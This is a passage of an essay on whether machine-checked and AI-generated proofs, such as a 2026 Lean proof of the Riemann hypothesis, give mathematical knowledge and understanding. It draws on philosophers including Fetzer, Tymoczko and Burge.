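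This is a serious problem for new definitions, but a formal proof would have helped with Euler's formula. Anyone who tried to prove it in Lean for all solids with flat faces would have got stuck, and might have discovered that the picture frame is a counterexample. DeMillo and Lipton go further and predict that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems. The Lean proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis contradict this prediction.

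DeMillo and Lipton next object that somebody has to check the checker. They say that a person who accepts one of OpenAI's Lean proofs must trust the AI model's reasoning, the translation into Lean, the compiler and the kernel. This list is too long. The kernel checks whatever the model produces, so the reader doesn't have to trust the model's reasoning, and the translation matters only for the statement being proved. The compiler and the kernel do have to be trusted, and DeMillo and Lipton are right to criticise the promise of "absolute correctness" on Lean's website. Their best evidence is the Collatz disproof, which two checkers wrongly accepted.

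They also warn of a "Single Point of Collapse", in which a false lemma in a shared library could undermine thousands of later results. But published papers can depend on false lemmas too, and those are harder to repair. Once developers have fixed a kernel, they can run a whole library through it again, whereas nobody can recheck every paper that cites a faulty one.

Finally, DeMillo and Lipton suppose that the definitions, the software and the proof are all perfect, and ask, "So what?" In their view, a proof is valuable because people can use its ideas elsewhere, whereas a machine's verdict conveys only one bit of information, verified or not.

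Knowing only that a theorem is true can still be useful. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, but his proof that the test is always right assumed the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's theorem covers the version Miller needed, so a programmer can now rely on the test without knowing why the hypothesis is true. Someone who grants that a proof is perfect and then asks "so what?" is no longer arguing against believing the theorem.

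### Abstract programs and physical machines

The philosopher James Fetzer criticised program verification for a different reason in 1988. He distinguished between a program as an abstract object and the same program running on a computer. Logic can establish what follows from the definition of an abstract program. A computer's behaviour also depends on its circuits and power supply, and evidence about those can come only from experience. So, Fetzer argued, nobody can prove that a physical machine will behave correctly.

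The bug in Lean's runtime is a good example, since it could have disrupted the compression program without making the theorem about it false.

Fetzer's point also applies to proof checkers, because a kernel has to run on a computer. Breitner can prove that con-leche's method never accepts a false statement, but he can't prove that a particular machine in Massachusetts carried it out correctly on 20 November. That doesn't make an error likely, and human readers, who are also physical systems, make mistakes much more often.

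The argument matters more for software than for theorems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis needs only one correct run of a sound checker, and people can repeat the run if they doubt it. But a bridge controller has to work every day, even if its memory fails.

### The four colour theorem

According to the four colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by reducing it to a finite number of cases, which they checked by computer because nobody could have done so by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this changed mathematics:

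1. A mathematician can survey a traditional proof, that is, follow the whole argument from beginning to end.
2. Nobody can survey the computer's part of Appel and Haken's proof.
3. So people believe the theorem partly because a machine ran and produced a certain result, as in an experiment.
4. So some mathematical knowledge is now empirical, like knowledge in physics.

Cutts (2026) makes a similar point about the Riemann proof in *AI is turning math into a science*. She writes that mathematicians used to be both telescope and astronomer, and that AI is changing this.

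Tymoczko's description of traditional proofs was too generous. Mathematicians announced in 1983 that they had finished classifying the finite simple groups. The proof ran through hundreds of articles by about a hundred people, and according to Fukui no referee ever read all of it. One case was still open, and closing it took more than 1,200 further pages, published in 2004. Anyone who used the classification was relying on other people's reports. If this makes knowledge empirical, part of mathematics would have become empirical even without computers. Hume would have said the same about a single mathematician with a long proof.

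In 1998 another philosopher, Tyler Burge, argued that using a computer to prove a theorem need not make our knowledge of it merely empirical. A person working through a long proof relies on memory to keep the earlier results available, but "my memory is reliable" isn't one of the proof's premises. Burge thought that people may also accept what others tell them without first collecting evidence that the speakers are reliable, as long as they have no reason for doubt. He argued that people can rely on a computer in the same way. They need eyes to read the screen, but their justification for believing the theorem need not come from what they see.

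The condition about doubt matters here because a mathematician who had just read about the Collatz disproof had a reason to doubt Lean. To remove that doubt, she would have had to find out which bugs the developers had fixed and which other checkers had accepted a proof, and she could learn that only from experience. Burge's argument therefore fits a trusting user better than the people who certified the Riemann proof.

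The strength of the evidence doesn't depend on whether philosophers count such knowledge as empirical. A result that several independent programs have confirmed may be more certain than a page of algebra that one person has checked unaided.

### What counts as a proof?

De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish two notions of proof in *After Math*. A logical proof is a valid derivation that a machine can check. An intelligible proof contains ideas that people can grasp, share and use to make progress. They argue that a genuine proof is both. Mathematicians rarely had to separate the two before AI, because nobody could produce a very complicated derivation without first understanding why the theorem was true.

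In a later article on the Riemann hypothesis, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede add that proofs are special because they give reasons that don't depend on anyone's testimony. In principle, a reader can check a proof without trusting anybody, but a reader could not do that with Alpöge's original 17 million lines.

But De Toffoli and Duede also write that a Lean formalisation "secures certainty". They deny that such a derivation is a proof in the full sense, though it could still be an excellent reason to believe the theorem. They apply the same standard to people and point out that an inspiring argument with gaps can hold a field back, because nobody knows whether to build on it.

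Other definitions of proof give different answers. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) sets out David Hilbert's definition, in which a proof is a sequence of formal statements, each either an axiom or derived from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Lean uses a different formal system, but its derivations meet the same kind of standard. Ordinary papers don't, and as far as Nesterov knows, no mathematician has ever tried to submit an article that kept strictly to Hilbert's system. At the other extreme, Cutts reports that the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg said a year in advance that a huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't be a proof at all, and "I just don't care that that exists."

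Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes results checked in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He doesn't think he knows a result until he has studied it and convinced himself. He uses an example from the mathematician David Bessis, the claim that a straight line can't cross a circle more than twice. Someone who tries to picture three crossings will fail, and will come to see why the claim is true.

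Friedman's description is accurate for people who can't read Lean or run a checker, but it is just as accurate for a mathematician who uses the classification of finite simple groups without having read the proof. An appeal to authority is also less worrying when other people can test the authority, as dozens did by compiling Alpöge's code.

The official statements were more sharply opposed. On 20 November the Association for Human Mathematics said in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no mathematician could confirm "with full certainty that the proof is correct". The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities announced their "full confidence" in it. They differed partly because the association wrote before the communities had announced the results of their checks. Also, no one can be fully certain that a long proof of any kind is correct.

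The Association for Human Mathematics also complained that nobody could claim to understand the document or to be responsible for it, and that mathematicians were becoming dependent on AI companies. Checking the proof could not resolve these complaints. The Lean and Mathlib communities didn't claim to understand the proof either, and said they looked forward to work that would explain its ideas.

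### Truth, understanding and mistakes about the statement

People on both sides often confuse three things that a proof can provide: knowledge that the theorem is true, an understanding of why it is true, and a way to catch a mistake about what was proved. *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* (2026), a physics paper, distinguishes them. It says that a proof checker can give very strong assurance that a formal theorem follows from its assumptions, but that this doesn't guarantee that the theorem matches the informal claim or explain why the claim is true.

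A person can confirm that a theorem is true without understanding it. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) says he downloaded all the formal proofs in OpenAI's October release and checked them by computer without understanding any of them. He also quotes Kevin Buzzard on the Riemann hypothesis: "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that to understand something is to "make it fit in your brain" so well that you could work out the result again from the idea. He wouldn't need a calculator to reject the claim that 131 times 137 is four million, because the product of two odd numbers is always odd. This kind of understanding also lets people catch errors, and it applies to other multiplications.

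A convincing idea can still be wrong. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, wrote a 60-page argument that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A magic square is a grid of numbers in which every row, column and diagonal has the same sum. A reviewer found no error but thought the proof was probably wrong, and advised him to formalise it in Lean.

With AI agents doing most of the typing, Fukui got through many of the cases but couldn't finish. He had shown that certain polynomials weren't perfect squares and assumed that their values were never square numbers. But *t*² + 1, for example, isn't the square of a polynomial, yet it equals 1, a square number, when *t* is 0. To continue, he had to write the missing claim as a separate assumption, and then he saw that he had never proved it.

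Filippo Nuccio, who helps maintain Mathlib, argues in *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that people understand mathematics better by formalising it. Fukui's experience supports him, but Fukui found the gap because he had to work out why Lean wouldn't accept a step. Someone who receives a finished derivation from a machine can learn whether it is valid without doing that work.

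Catching a mistake in the statement takes a different kind of understanding. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-known ones, have real part 1/2. The function has no value at *s* = 1, but a function in Lean needs a value everywhere, so Mathlib's definition produces one there. Buzzard and Ellenberg noticed that if this value had been 0, an early Lean version of the hypothesis would have been false even if the hypothesis itself is true, because *s* = 1 would have counted as a zero with real part 1. According to Fukui, two other mathematicians showed that the value is about −0.98, and the current version excludes *s* = 1 anyway.

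To notice this problem, they had to know what the zeta function is and how Lean treats missing values, but they didn't need any idea of how to prove the hypothesis.

Sutherland found a way to make the statement accessible to more people. He combined Alpöge's theorem with a formal proof that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality published by Jeffrey Lagarias. For every positive whole number *n*, let σ(*n*) be the sum of the numbers that divide it, and let H be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*. The inequality is:

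σ(*n*) ≤ H + e^H × ln(H)

For *n* = 12, the left side is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 28, and the right side is about 28.32. A reader with a calculator can try other numbers and see exactly what the inequality means, but whether it holds for all numbers still depends on the 17 million lines.

In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argues that understanding can't be separated from usefulness, because people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. Miller's test suggests that this is too strong a claim about every use of a theorem, but it is more convincing when applied to choosing which theorem to ask for.

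### What digestion adds

In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao asks what mathematicians should do with a proof that a machine has verified but nobody understands. He wants them to give less credit for finding a proof first and more for what he calls digestion. This includes explaining the proof, refereeing it and eventually giving the theorem "its right proof rather than its first proof" (quoted by McBurnett).

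According to Torres, Tao describes a scale with proofs that people can read at one end and proofs available only as Lean code at the other, which is where he places the Riemann proof. The table places other results on the same scale, but only the original Riemann proof's position comes from Tao.

| Result | What people could read |
|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Wiles's proof and three decades of work explaining it |
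| Unit-distance conjecture, disproved in May 2026 | A paper that people had edited |
| Navier–Stokes blowup, September 2026 | A paper whose argument differs in places from the Lean proof |
| Riemann hypothesis, end of November 2026 | A shorter Lean proof and a 265-page guide that leaves some claims unproved |
| Riemann hypothesis, 20 November 2026 | 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note that didn't contain the proof |

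The unit-distance conjecture is about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, given a fixed number of points on a flat surface. Four points can form at most five such pairs, which they do when they are the corners of two equilateral triangles that share a side one unit long. Paul Erdős conjectured that, for large numbers of points, the maximum number of pairs grows only very slightly faster than the number of points. An OpenAI model disproved this about 80 years later.

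People edited the model's argument into a paper. According to one anonymous commenter in the online discussion *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, the model's final answer didn't credit earlier work, while the edited paper did. Credits matter because readers can use them to find where each tool came from, look up what else it does, and try it on another problem. They also show which published results an argument depends on, so a reader who knows that one of those results has an extra condition can check whether the argument meets it.

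Not every machine proof needs this much help. Physics World describes another of Erdős's problems, which people had failed to solve for 60 years. A language model solved it with a correct proof of less than a page, using a different approach from the one Erdős had suggested. So De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's second premise, that nobody can read what machines produce, is false for some machine proofs and may become false for others after people or programs rewrite them.

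The Riemann proof has only started to change in this way. The 265-page guide derives the central inequality from 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove, so readers can follow part of the argument but can't use the guide as a complete proof. Three days after the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result, three mathematicians proposed a public collaboration to write a proof that people can read. Fukui calls the missing explanation an "understanding debt". He points out that the theorem is settled without this explanation, but that mathematicians can't apply the proof's main idea to another problem until somebody understands why it works.
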